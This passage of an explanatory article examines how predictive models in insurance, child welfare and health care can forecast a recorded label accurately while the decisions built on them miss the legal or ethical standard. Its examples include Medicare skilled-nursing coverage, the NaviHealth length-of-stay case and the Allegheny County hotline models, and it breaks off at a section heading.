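# Mismatch between what a model predicts and the legal or ethical criterion it is used to enforce

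## What a model predicts and what a decision rule asks

Insurers, courts, welfare agencies and universities use predictive models to help decide individual cases. These models estimate quantities recorded in past cases, such as days spent in a nursing facility, medical costs or new arrests. The decision should follow a legal or ethical standard, which often concerns something nobody recorded, such as whether a patient still needs skilled care. A model can therefore predict its quantity well while the decisions based on it fail to meet the standard.

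In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news outlet STAT that an algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and that her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her pain was at the top of the scale, according to medical notes from that June, and she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed for more than three weeks of treatment. NaviHealth, the company behind the algorithm, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

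Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer provided her US Medicare benefits and had to apply Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare covers care in a skilled nursing facility, often after a hospital stay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the patient must require skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, of a kind that as a practical matter only such a facility can provide. The test does not depend on how long similar patients usually stay or on how well the patient will recover. The Social Security Administration's *Daily Skilled Service* (2022), a page of its staff manual, says that a terminal cancer patient with a few months to live may still qualify.

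The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, later applied the point to software. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a plan may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

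### From a recorded label to a decision

Developers build a predictive model from past cases, each with some facts known at the start, such as age, diagnosis and living situation, and one recorded result. The quantity they want to forecast is the *prediction target*, and its recorded value in a past case is that case's *label*. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The developers then test the model on past cases they had set aside, measuring how far its outputs fall from those cases' labels. The *governing criterion*, the legal or ethical standard that the decision should apply, plays no part in training or testing unless somebody has put it into the labels.

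A facility records the day a patient leaves because billing depends on it. It is much less likely to have recorded, for every patient and every day, whether she still met Medicare's test. So the departure date becomes the label, and it reflects everything that affected when she left. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," the physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer told STAT, as quoted in the AI Incident Database. People also leave because they cannot pay or have poor insurance.

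This is common well beyond health insurance. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage* and found that they assembled prediction targets from the data they already had. One who worked on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, a target other teams had used for similar projects.

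An organisation turns a model's output, or score, into a decision by attaching a consequence to it. The simplest way is to set a threshold, as when a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds some figure. Where places are scarce, the organisation may rank people instead. A programme with 200 places takes the 200 applicants with the highest scores, so each applicant's result depends on who else applied.

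A staff target is harder to spot. According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, or about four hours for a 16.6-day stay. Under a target like that, human reviewers have strong reasons to follow the score even if the written procedure calls it a guide and leaves the decision to them. Someone checking such a system therefore has to look at how managers judge their staff as well as at the software.

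### Constructs, proxies and two senses of "criterion"

Many qualities that matter to a decision, such as health need and dangerousness, cannot be observed directly. Social scientists call such a quality a *construct* and infer it from things they can observe. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded construct or governing criterion. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

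Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate these terms with socioeconomic status. Income is a plausible proxy for most people, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income. They stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree. The practical question is whether a proxy is good enough for a given decision, and for whom it fails.

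The word "criterion" can be confusing here because psychologists who study testing use it differently. For them, *criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score agrees with or predicts a chosen outside measure. An admissions test has criterion validity if its scores track later grades. The outside measure is a recorded variable, and it may not match what the law requires. A discharge model could have excellent criterion validity for recorded length of stay, but that wouldn't show whether its scores bear on the governing criterion, the need for daily skilled care. To interpret a vendor's report that a tool has "criterion validity", a reader needs to know which variable the scores were compared with.

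A governing criterion can also be only partly a construct. Medicare's test includes plain facts, such as whether the patient received inpatient hospital care for the same condition, as well as judgments about what care she requires.

### A perfect forecast with wrong decisions

In this invented example, a model forecasts the day each of eight past patients left a skilled nursing facility, and every forecast is correct. The insurer ends coverage on the forecast day, on the ground that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. The fourth column gives the day that need actually ended, as a careful clinical review might establish it.

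| Patient | Forecast and actual day of departure | Why the patient left that day | Day the need for daily skilled care ended | Ending coverage on the forecast day is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Recovered | 12 | Right |
| B | 15 | Plan stopped paying | 22 | 7 days too early |
| C | 20 | Had been waiting for a home aide | 13 | 7 days too late |
| D | 17 | Recovered | 17 | Right |
| E | 21 | Could not afford the daily charge | 27 | 6 days too early |
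| F | 14 | Plan stopped paying | 20 | 6 days too early |
| G | 25 | Recovered | 25 | Right |
| H | 30 | Had been waiting for a place in a care home | 18 | 12 days too late |

All the forecasts are correct, but five of the eight decisions are wrong. Patients B and F, for example, left on the forecast day because a plan had stopped paying. An insurer that treats the forecast as evidence of recovery therefore repeats the earlier refusal to pay.

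The totals would not reveal the problem. Together, the eight patients stayed 154 days and needed skilled care for 154 days, because the days cut off too early and the days paid for too long happen to cancel out. An insurer could use this model to plan next year's budget without worry. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that social scientists also rely on proxies, but mostly to describe groups, and that a mismatch can matter far more once the proxy is used to decide individual cases.

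Testing on new cases would not reveal the mismatch either, if those cases carry the same kind of label. Passi and Barocas (2019) argue in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when the same labelling errors run through both the training data and the test data, nobody can tell which of the model's outputs are wrong. That is true for anyone who looks only at those data. The fourth column of the table contains information from outside them, which somebody has to obtain by examining patients or their charts.

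The example is extreme, since real forecasts are never perfect and a real gap may be narrower. Wang and colleagues accept that a recorded target will nearly always differ somewhat from what it is meant to measure. The size of the gap also depends on the decision. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial needs a forecast, because the legal question is partly about what the defendant will do. The gap in that case is between two future events, a crime and an arrest.

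### Inaccuracy, unequal errors and gaming

People often take the mismatch for some other fault, and then apply a remedy that leaves it in place.

This mismatch is most often confused with inaccuracy, which is a model's failure to predict its own target. Wang and colleagues describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.) More data or a better algorithm might fix such inaccuracy, but neither would help with the eight patients in the table, because the model there has no forecasting error left to remove. A model can also have both faults. *A Validity Perspective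 on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) observes that a model that looks accurate on re-arrest may be quite inaccurate on actual crime.

A fairness audit typically compares error rates between groups, such as the shares of Black and white defendants whom a tool wrongly marks as high risk. "Wrongly" usually means "contrary to the label". In the invented example, every error rate measured against the labels is zero, so the model passes such an audit no matter how the patients are grouped. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. Unfairness between groups and predicting the wrong quantity overlap when a proxy is less accurate for one group than for another, as when medical costs are used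 as a proxy for health need and understate the needs of Black patients. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a prerequisite for judging fairness, which seems right because an error rate means little unless we know what counts as an error.

Gaming requires people to change their behaviour because a measure affects them. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical US state that grants driving licences by predicted accident risk, an example that helps distinguish gaming from a mismatch in what the model predicts. Some families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, which is gaming and begins only once the system is in use. But the developers had also trained the model on speeding violations because accidents were too rare, and that mismatch existed before anyone had heard of the system. Keeping the formula secret might slow the gaming, but the model would still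 be predicting speeding violations rather than accidents.

### How machine learning came to see the problem

Much early work on fairness in machine learning took the prediction target as given and examined the finished model. Passi and Barocas studied the earlier stage, when the target is chosen. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large US company, and their paper follows one of the team's projects, for a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people with poor or limited credit histories who wanted car loans, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better-quality leads.

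The team first defined a lead's quality as whether a given dealer could finance the person. But few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data. The team then turned to credit scores. It had rough score ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict scores for the rest. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved a borrower's chances of getting financed, so the team chose to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas call this "a chain of proxies", in which the credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for the chance of finance, which stood for quality.

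The company halted the project because the models were little better than chance near the 500 mark. If the models had worked, people they placed below 500 would not have reached any dealer, even though some dealers might have lent to such people before. The team did not debate that consequence. Each substitution had solved a practical problem, and a reviewer who saw only the last one would have thought it was a technical detail.

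Jacobs and Wallach provided terms for describing what had gone wrong in cases like this. Their paper, which circulated from December 2019 and appeared at a conference on fairness in computing in 2021, applied ideas that psychology, education and political science had long used to judge measurements. It argued that many known harms of computational systems came from a mismatch between a construct and the way developers had measured it. One of their examples, the British benefits system Universal Credit, involves no forecasting. Human Rights Watch had reported that the system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A person paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

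Later, Coston and colleagues called this gap "target misalignment," and Wang and colleagues called it "target-construct mismatch." *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade the output of other systems.

Practice has changed less. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed thought about validity, mostly without using the formal terms, but they treated it as flexible and tolerated imperfections that made a project simpler or cheaper. Several were stricter about predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 as the cut-off for going ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because performance can be reduced to a single number, while judging validity requires several sources of evidence.

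## Breaking the governing criterion into parts that can be checked

To compare a score with a governing criterion, a reviewer needs a full description of both. The phrase "medical necessity" is too short to serve as one. Someone who had only that phrase and a forecast of 16.6 days could argue either way about whether they match. She can get the detail she needs by answering seven questions about the standard:

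1. What quality or fact does it name?
2. Does it concern the past, the present or the future?
3. Does it concern this person, or a group of people like her?
4. What alternative should the decision-maker compare it with?
5. How much is enough?
6. What evidence must the decision-maker consider, and what may not settle the matter?
7. Who must decide?

The reviewer should take the answers from the text in force, not from a vendor's summary, and note the provision beside each one. Conditions joined by "and" need separate lines, because failing any one of them is enough for a refusal. Where the text has no answer, the reviewer should record that too, because someone will have to use judgment there and a developer could otherwise fill the gap without telling anyone.

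The questions about time and groups matter most for forecasts, because a model predicts a patient's future from what happened to similar patients. Some standards call for that kind of prediction, while others depend on what is true of one person today.

### The conditions for Medicare coverage

Before Medicare pays for skilled nursing, 42 U.S.C. 1395f(a)(2)(B) requires a physician or another authorised clinician to certify that the patient needs daily skilled care, that only a facility can practically provide it, and that it is for a condition connected with the patient's hospital treatment.

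The regulations in 42 CFR 409.30 to 409.35 give the details, and 42 CFR 422.101(b)(2) requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow them. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, shows both as of 9 July 2026. The list of skilled services in § 409.33 has not changed since 1999, but the government amended § 422.101 in April 2026, so a reviewer should record the date of the text she used.

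The main conditions, with examples that leave little room for dispute, are these:

| Condition | A clear yes | A clear no |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needs a skilled service | Intravenous feeding, or treatment of extensive bedsores | Only help with dressing, eating and using the toilet |
| She needs it daily | Nursing seven days a week | A nurse's visit twice a week |
| It is for a qualifying condition | The hip fracture that put her in hospital | A condition that began earlier and that the hospital did not treat |
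| Only a facility can practically provide it | Travelling to the nearest alternative would be an excessive physical hardship | She can attend daily therapy as an outpatient, without hardship and at lower cost |

The third condition has an exception for Medicare Advantage plans, which may cover a stay without a prior hospital stay. The services must also be reasonable and necessary for the patient's illness or injury. The 2014 revision of the Medicare Benefit Policy Manual applies this requirement to their duration and quantity too. For instance, irrigating a catheter may be a skilled service, but doing it every day may not be reasonable.

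A list of the services a patient received does not always show whether she needed skilled care. The regulations describe an elderly patient with diabetes and angina who is recovering from a broken hip. She needs skin care, medication, a special diet, exercise and observation. A properly instructed person without professional training could provide any one of these services. But because her risk of complications is high, someone has to understand how the services affect one another, and managing the whole plan takes a nurse's skills. The regulations state that the clinical record does not always identify this kind of skilled management, so a dataset built from recorded services could miss it.

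The opposite error is also possible. The Social Security Administration explains that giving a vitamin pill to a patient too confused to take it herself is not a skilled service, even if state law reserves the task for licensed nurses. Staffing records would show a nurse at the bedside whether or not the service was skilled.

### Time, comparison, evidence and authority

The statute requires that the patient "needs or needed" the care, with the past tense applying to later reviews. Under § 409.30, Medicare pays only for days on which the patient both needs and receives care at this level.

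Congress wrote forecasts into other conditions in the same subsection. For inpatient psychiatric treatment, unless the stay is for diagnosis, the clinician certifies that treatment can reasonably be expected to improve the patient's condition. For hospice care, doctors certify that the patient is terminally ill, based on their judgment of the illness's normal course. For a critical access hospital, a type of small rural hospital, a physician certifies that the patient can reasonably be expected to leave or transfer within 96 hours. A length-of-stay forecast would be directly relevant to that 96-hour condition, but the skilled nursing provision has no similar condition.

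Clinicians still have to think ahead, since a therapist who wants to slow a patient's decline must consider what would happen without therapy. CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services* (2026) says a reviewer should judge the patient's condition as it appeared when the provider ordered the services. If there was good reason then to expect a service to help, the reviewer shouldn't deny it later because the results have not yet appeared. That expectation is about the effect of the care, not the date the patient will go home.

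Medicare does use one group-based shortcut for nursing facilities. From the start of a stay until an assessment date no later than the eighth day, it presumes that a patient meets the level-of-care test if staff have correctly placed her in certain payment categories. Under the manual, a patient outside those categories gets an individual decision, so the classification alone cannot justify refusing her.

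The rule for home health care is more specific. Under § 409.44(a), a reviewer may not deny coverage based solely on general inferences about patients with similar diagnoses or on data about how much care people generally use. This provision covers decisions by Medicare's own contractors about care at home, not an insurer's use of a length-of-stay model for nursing-facility care. Anyone assessing such a model needs to rely on the provisions for nursing facilities.

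The relevant comparison there is between places where this patient could get her care. The decision-maker considers her condition and whether cheaper alternatives are available and feasible, but may not consider whether Medicare would pay for them. Even a patient who can travel may qualify, for example if the only other option is a daily ambulance ride and the facility would cost less.

Some of the thresholds are exact. "Daily" means seven days a week, or at least five for rehabilitation where therapists are not available every day, and a break of a day or two for extreme fatigue need not end coverage. Tube feeding counts as skilled if it supplies at least 26% of the patient's calories and at least 501 millilitres of fluid each day. Medicare also pays for no more than 100 days in a benefit period, but a patient who reaches that limit may still need just as much skilled care.

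The evidence a private plan must use is in § 422.101(c)(1), the paragraph behind CMS's 2024 guidance on algorithms. According to the eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the plan must base a medical-necessity decision on *all* of the following:

- Medicare's coverage criteria, together with any further criteria the section allows
- whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the statute
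- the patient's own medical history, including her diagnoses and functional status, along with physician recommendations and clinical notes
- where appropriate, the involvement of the plan's medical director.

The plan may not deny basic benefits based on any other coverage criteria. A plan that applied the right criteria without reading the clinical notes would break this rule even if it reached the right result.

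A physician certifies the need and recertifies it during the stay. A nurse practitioner or similar clinician can do this instead if they work with a physician and have no employment relationship with the facility. The plan separately makes its own medical-necessity decision, and neither provision leaves the decision to a software supplier.

A developer training a model on past refusals also needs to know whether each one was about the patient or her paperwork. In its 2024 data for traditional Medicare, CMS put the improper payment rate for inpatient claims from skilled nursing facilities at 17.9%, a projected $5.6 billion. Insufficient documentation accounted for 75.5% of the improper payments. A developer who treated those claims as examples of patients who did not need skilled care would mostly teach the model to recognise poor records.

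### Recovery and the *Jimmo* settlement

The idea that coverage ends when a patient stops improving was common enough to lead to a lawsuit. In *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, Medicare patients and advocacy groups alleged that reviewers were refusing skilled care to people with little prospect of improving. The government settled in January 2013 and agreed to clarify its manuals. In a fact sheet on the settlement, HHS, the department that contains CMS, maintained that Medicare had never supported an "Improvement Standard" as a rule of thumb.

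The regulation, at § 409.32(c), already provided that a patient's restoration potential (her prospects of recovering function) is not the deciding factor, because she may need skilled services to prevent further deterioration or to keep the abilities she has. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding Jimmo Settlement Agreement*, last modified in March 2026, confirms that coverage depends on the need for skilled care and that Medicare Advantage plans must apply the same standard. The 2014 manual revision also bars reviewers from using a diagnosis or prognosis as the sole factor in deciding that a service is not skilled.

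The settlement did not widen eligibility. If a patient stops improving, someone has to determine whether she needs skilled care to maintain her condition or slow her decline. If she does, her clinicians write a new plan with maintenance goals. Otherwise, coverage ends. A patient with Parkinson's disease, for example, may need a qualified therapist to design exercises that preserve her ability to move. Once she has learned them, having an aide supervise the routine does not count as skilled care.

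A patient may therefore qualify for coverage with no prospect of recovery, or fail to qualify while still far from well. Frances Walter, the Wisconsin patient whose insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. The regulations class that help as personal care, which on its own would not have entitled her to coverage. Her eligibility depended on whether she still needed nursing or therapy from skilled staff every day, and whether only a facility could practically provide it.

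Human reviewers made this substitution without any algorithm. The insurer Sunflower Health Plan has posted answers about the settlement that describe contractors who blamed denials on poor recovery prospects when the real reason was that the patient no longer needed skilled care. The answers call this "shorthand" improper because it conveys the wrong policy and fails to analyse the claim accurately. The Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Jimmo Summary FAQ and CMS Material* (2023) describes implementation since the settlement as "inconsistent, at best", including by Medicare Advantage plans. The centre helped bring the case, so it is not neutral, but its complaint is a reason to check whether old denials used the wrong test before training a model on them.

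### Which patients "need it most"?

Ethical criteria seldom come with regulations attached. Suppose a health system runs a programme in which nurses visit and telephone patients to keep them out of hospital, and its managers want to offer places to "those who need it most". Need could mean at least four things here:

- *Present illness* is how unwell a patient is today.
- *Urgency* is how soon help must start if it is to work.
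- *Capacity to benefit* is how much better she would do with the programme than without it.
- *Worst prospects without help* means the poorest expected outcome if she gets no place.

The four invented patients below are competing for one place.

| Patient's condition | Health today (0 worst, 100 best) | Help must start within | Chance of an emergency hospital stay this year without the programme | Chance with the programme |
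|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but stable lung disease | 25 | 40 weeks | 50% | 45% |
| Infected foot wound | 60 | 1 week | 40% | 20% |
| Badly controlled asthma | 70 | 12 weeks | 60% | 15% |
| Advancing heart failure | 40 | 8 weeks | 90% | 80% |

Each of the four patients ranks first under a different meaning of need. The patient with lung disease is the sickest today, and the one with the foot wound has the least time. The asthma patient would gain the most from the programme, which cuts her risk by 45 percentage points, compared with 20 for the foot wound, 10 for heart failure and 5 for lung disease. The patient with heart failure has the worst prospects without help.

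The disagreement depends partly on how many places there are. With two places, the heart failure patient gets one under present illness, urgency and worst prospects, and misses out only under capacity to benefit. So managers don't always have to decide which interpretation is right before they act. They can rank a sample of real patients by each one and see whether the same people get places.

Where the rankings differ, the managers have to choose between them, because better data can't settle which one is right. Giving places to people like the asthma patient would keep about 45 in every 100 of them out of hospital, compared with 10 in every 100 of those like the heart failure patient. If the aim is to prevent as many hospital stays as possible, that is a good argument for ranking by capacity to benefit. But a programme that always ranked this way would keep passing over people who are gravely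 ill and hard to treat, and many would think those people have the stronger claim. The managers may prefer a combination, such as taking urgent cases first and ranking everyone else by benefit. They should write down their choice before a data scientist picks a label.

The choice changes what a model would have to predict. A forecast of hospital stays among patients outside the programme is at least aimed at "worst prospects without help". Capacity to benefit is the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without the programme, and no patient's record can contain both. A high forecast risk can't substitute for that difference, as the example of the heart failure patient shows.

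"Benefit" can mean either improving or doing better than one would have done otherwise. A patient whose condition stays the same with skilled therapy but would have declined without it has benefited only in the second sense. The *Jimmo* settlement concerned people in that position. An organisation that measures benefit as the change in a patient's condition between admission and discharge will record no benefit for them.

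The word "most" also makes this criterion different from Medicare's. Whether a patient's need is enough for the nurse programme depends on who else has applied and how many places there are, whereas a patient qualifies for skilled nursing under Medicare regardless of anyone else's needs.

### Whether vague standards can be mismatched

Someone defending a predictive tool might say that the standards are too imprecise to be broken down this way. "Reasonable and necessary" leaves a lot to judgment, and two competent doctors can read the same chart and disagree. The defender argues that if there is no settled fact about whether a patient needs skilled care, a score cannot be wrong about it, and a model at least treats similar patients alike.

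The regulations allow for some vagueness in coverage criteria. Under § 422.101(b)(6), the criteria may be "not fully established", for example when a plan needs additional criteria to apply general provisions consistently.

The usual reply is that some cases are clear even if borderline ones are disputed. This reply holds up well for skilled nursing, because § 409.33 lists both services that count as skilled and services that don't. A patient who needs intravenous feeding every day, for the condition that put her in hospital, and who cannot practically get it elsewhere, meets the main conditions on any reasonable reading. If a plan ended her coverage because similar patients had usually left by then, the decision would be wrong no matter how doctors settled the harder cases. Continuing to pay for someone who needed only routine eye drops and help with meals would be just as wrong.

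The reply has limits. Even the listed examples can change category. Routine care of a plaster cast is normally unskilled, but a skin condition under the cast may require skilled staff to watch for complications. The lists also give much less guidance on how long a service remains reasonable than on whether it is skilled, and insurers and patients often argue about duration. Clear cases might also be rare among the decisions a tool influences. If so, showing that the tool handles them badly would establish a mismatch without showing that it does much harm. Reviewing a sample of real charts would show how many of these decisions are clear.

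Even in a borderline case, a plan may not base its decision on a forbidden ground. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs another week of daily therapy, but poor restoration potential still cannot be the deciding factor. If it is, the decision is improper, even if a careful reviewer might have reached the same result on permitted grounds.

The regulation also requires a plan that fills the gaps with its own coverage criteria to publish them, base them on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature, and list its sources. If the criteria supplement a general provision, the plan must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harms, including harm from delayed or reduced access to care. An unpublished rule that ends coverage on the day a patient is predicted to leave would not meet those conditions, even if the plan applied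 it consistently.

The objection is stronger where a standard leaves the aim to whoever applies it. The data science team that tried to sort car-loan leads by "quality" had no outside definition to follow, and the company could define quality as it liked within the law. Choosing a prediction target in such a case partly sets the criterion, but the people with authority over the policy should still know that they are making that choice.

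A reviewer can allow for vagueness by marking each condition in each sample case as clearly met, clearly not met, or disputed. If two clinicians who know the rules disagree about whether a case meets a condition, the reviewer should mark it as disputed and record both clinicians' reasons. The reviewer should not use the score to settle the disagreement, because the review is meant to find out whether the score deserves any weight.

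## Finding out what the model actually predicts

Once a reviewer has written out the governing criterion, she needs an equally exact description of what the score predicts. The score's name isn't enough, because a developer can call a score "risk" or "need" regardless of what the model learned to forecast, and even a plain name leaves out a lot. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that a model built to "predict heart disease" predicts it for one mix of patients, under one set of rules for tests and medication.

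### The target record

A *target record* describes the prediction target in five written entries. The example in the table comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation, or "screen out" the call. Coston, Mishler and colleagues used the hotline's records to build and compare risk models in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019).

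| Entry | What to write down | Allegheny example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact column in the data and the rule that fills it | Whether anyone reports the child to the hotline again |
| People | Which cases the data include, and which have no recorded outcome | More than 30,000 past calls, screened in or out |
| Time window | When the period for the outcome starts and ends | Six months |
| Forecast point | When the model runs, and what people know by then | When a call comes in, before the worker decides; the model can use details of the call and county records |
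| Decisions | What anyone did after the forecast point that could change the outcome | Workers investigated about half the calls, and some families then received services |

The label entry needs more detail than a name such as "length of stay". A forecast of 16.6 days means different things depending on what value the developer entered for patients who died in the facility or went back to hospital, and on whether the count stopped at 100 days.

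The people in the data may also differ from the people the model will score. Some labels exist only for those who received a particular decision, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the police would have arrested him again had he been released. The Allegheny researchers faced this problem when choosing their label. Earlier work on the hotline had predicted foster care placement, but the records show that outcome only for investigated cases, so they could not use it to learn what happens when nobody investigates. A new report to the hotline is only a proxy for harm, but it can occur whether or not the first report was investigated.

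The time window determines which events count. With a six-month window, a child who is reported again in the seventh month is recorded as having no further report.

The model can use only what people know by the forecast point. Suppose a developer includes a column that staff fill in later, such as whether the family accepted services. The model may do very well in testing, but the column will be empty when a call worker needs the score. The decisions entry covers everything after the forecast point that could have changed the outcome.

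Most of this information is in the data dictionary, the training code and the list of excluded cases, so the reviewer should ask for those rather than a summary. If a vendor refuses to provide them, the reviewer should enter "unknown". If the decisions entry stays unknown, nobody can tell whether the score describes people's risk with help or without it.

### How past decisions change the recorded outcomes

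According to Liu and colleagues, developers commonly train on all past cases without modelling the decisions made in them. This is a problem when those decisions were meant to change the outcome. An investigation may lead to counselling and home visits, after which nobody reports the family again, even if the child was in serious danger at the time of the first call. This effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes is called *decision dependency*.

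The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors often use a risk score to decide whom to treat. This makes sense only if the score gives the patient's risk without treatment. But Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) explain in *Invited Commentary* that some patients in the data started treatment between the time of prediction and the outcome, which they call "treatment drop-in".

Let X be the facts known about a person at the forecast point. Let Y be the recorded outcome, 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let T be the past decision, 1 if the person received help and 0 if not. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among people with the facts X. But someone deciding whether to help wants to know E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without help. Nobody observes Y(0) for people who received help.

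The two quantities can rank people in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who received help | 80% | 10% |
| Risk without help | 50% | 30% |
| Risk with help | 20% | 10% |
| Bad outcomes among people with help | 160 of 800 | 10 of 100 |
| Bad outcomes among people without help | 100 of 200 | 270 of 900 |
| Recorded risk | 260 of 1,000, or 26% | 280 of 1,000, or 28% |

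Group A is in much greater danger without help, but its recorded risk is lower because most of its members got help and the help worked. Forecasts of 26% for A and 28% for B would be accurate on new cases as long as the organisation kept helping the same share of each group. Once it uses the forecasts to decide whom to help, those shares change. Suppose it has 1,000 places and gives them all to B because B's forecast is higher. Then 500 people in A and 100 in B have the bad outcome, a total of 600. If the places had gone to A, the total would have been 500.

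E[Y | X] is the right quantity for budgeting if the organisation expects to carry on as before. The forecast becomes unreliable when practice changes, for example when a pilot programme ends or expands. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's argument that risk tools in criminal justice can make "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because they rely on data from before recent bail reforms and new pretrial services. The decisions entry should therefore include the dates of any changes in practice.

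E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help, does not measure how much a person would benefit from help, as with the heart failure patient competing for a place in the nurse programme. Group A happens to have both the higher risk without help and the larger benefit from it, a reduction of 30 percentage points compared with 20 for group B. According to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026), a medical review, most available models in that field estimate a patient's prognosis under the care patients actually received, not the comparative effects of different treatments.

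### Estimating the outcome without help

The records of people who went without help may be enough to estimate Y(0) for everyone, if three assumptions hold:

- *Consistency* means that the outcome recorded for a person without help is her Y(0). Helping one person must also leave other people's outcomes unchanged.
- *Ignorability* means that, among people with the same X, the decision to help had no connection with Y(0). In practice, X has to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.
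- *Overlap* means that P(T = 0 | X), the probability of going without help, is above zero for every kind of person the model will score.

The simplest route is to train the model only on untreated cases, meaning people who received no help:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Ignorability justifies the first step, and consistency justifies the second. In the example, 100 of the 200 untreated people in group A had the bad outcome (50%), compared with 270 of 900 in group B (30%). Group A now has the higher estimated risk.

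The other route is *inverse-propensity weighting*. It gives treated people a weight of zero and each untreated person a weight of w = 1 / P(T = 0 | X), so that people who were unlikely to go without help count for more:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X]

In group A, one person in five went without help, so each of those people counts five times. Their 100 bad outcomes become 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. In group B, the weight is 1 / 0.9, so 270 bad outcomes become 300, or 30%.

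The routes agree exactly when there are only two groups, but they can differ when one simple model has to fit many kinds of people. The untreated cases here include 900 people from B and only 200 from A, so a model trained on them without weights will fit B more closely. Weighting restores each group to 1,000, but a few people with very large weights can dominate the result. In Allegheny County, Coston and colleagues found that reweighting the untreated cases did not improve their model, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible method.

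Both routes fail if the assumptions are false. Suppose half of group A is frail, with a 70% risk without help, and the other half has a 30% risk, so the average is still 50%. Caseworkers can tell by telephone who is frail but don't record it, and they help all 500 frail people and 300 of the others. The 200 people left without help all have a 30% risk, so both routes put group A's risk at 30%, the same as group B's. Ignorability has failed, and nobody could tell from the data. If the caseworkers had recorded frailty, overlap would fail instead, because a model would have no cases of frail people without help to learn from.

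A reviewer therefore has to ask the people who made the past decisions what they knew that isn't in the data. She should also ask whether there were types of cases in which they always helped.

### Testing the Allegheny models

Coston and colleagues trained one model on all the Allegheny calls and another only on calls that workers had screened out. The model trained on all calls looked better when both were measured against the recorded outcomes of all calls. The two did equally well on screened-out calls alone. The model trained on screened-out calls did better when both were measured against estimates of what would have happened to every family without an investigation.

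That last test starts from a predicted Y(0) for each call and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors on screened-out calls:

estimated average of Y(0) = average of [ s(X) + w × (Y − s(X)) ]

Here s(X) is the predicted risk without an investigation, and w is the same weight as before. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because it works if either the model of the outcome or the model of past decisions is right. It still depends on ignorability.

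The ordinary test favoured the wrong model because the screened-in calls included families whose risk had fallen after services intervened. The model trained on screened-out calls correctly gave these families high scores, but the test counted those scores as errors.

Since the doubly robust test rests on the same assumptions as the training, the researchers also looked at what social workers did later. If the model trained on all calls were used to select half of them for investigation, it would screen out nearly half of the cases in which workers later placed a child outside the home. The other model would screen out 27%. The AUC for predicting placement was 0.48 for the model trained on all calls, slightly worse than chance, and 0.62 for the other. An AUC of 0.62 is still weak, and the check assumes that social workers are good judges of risk. But a score meant to find children in danger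 should predict placement at least as well as chance.

Decision dependency can also mislead a fairness audit. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where every pupil who has a tutor passes the exam, but tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will mark some of those boys as likely to fail. They pass with tutoring, so an audit against recorded results counts them as false alarms. The model appears unfair to boys even though it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor.

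### How proxy error, selection and treatment effects combine

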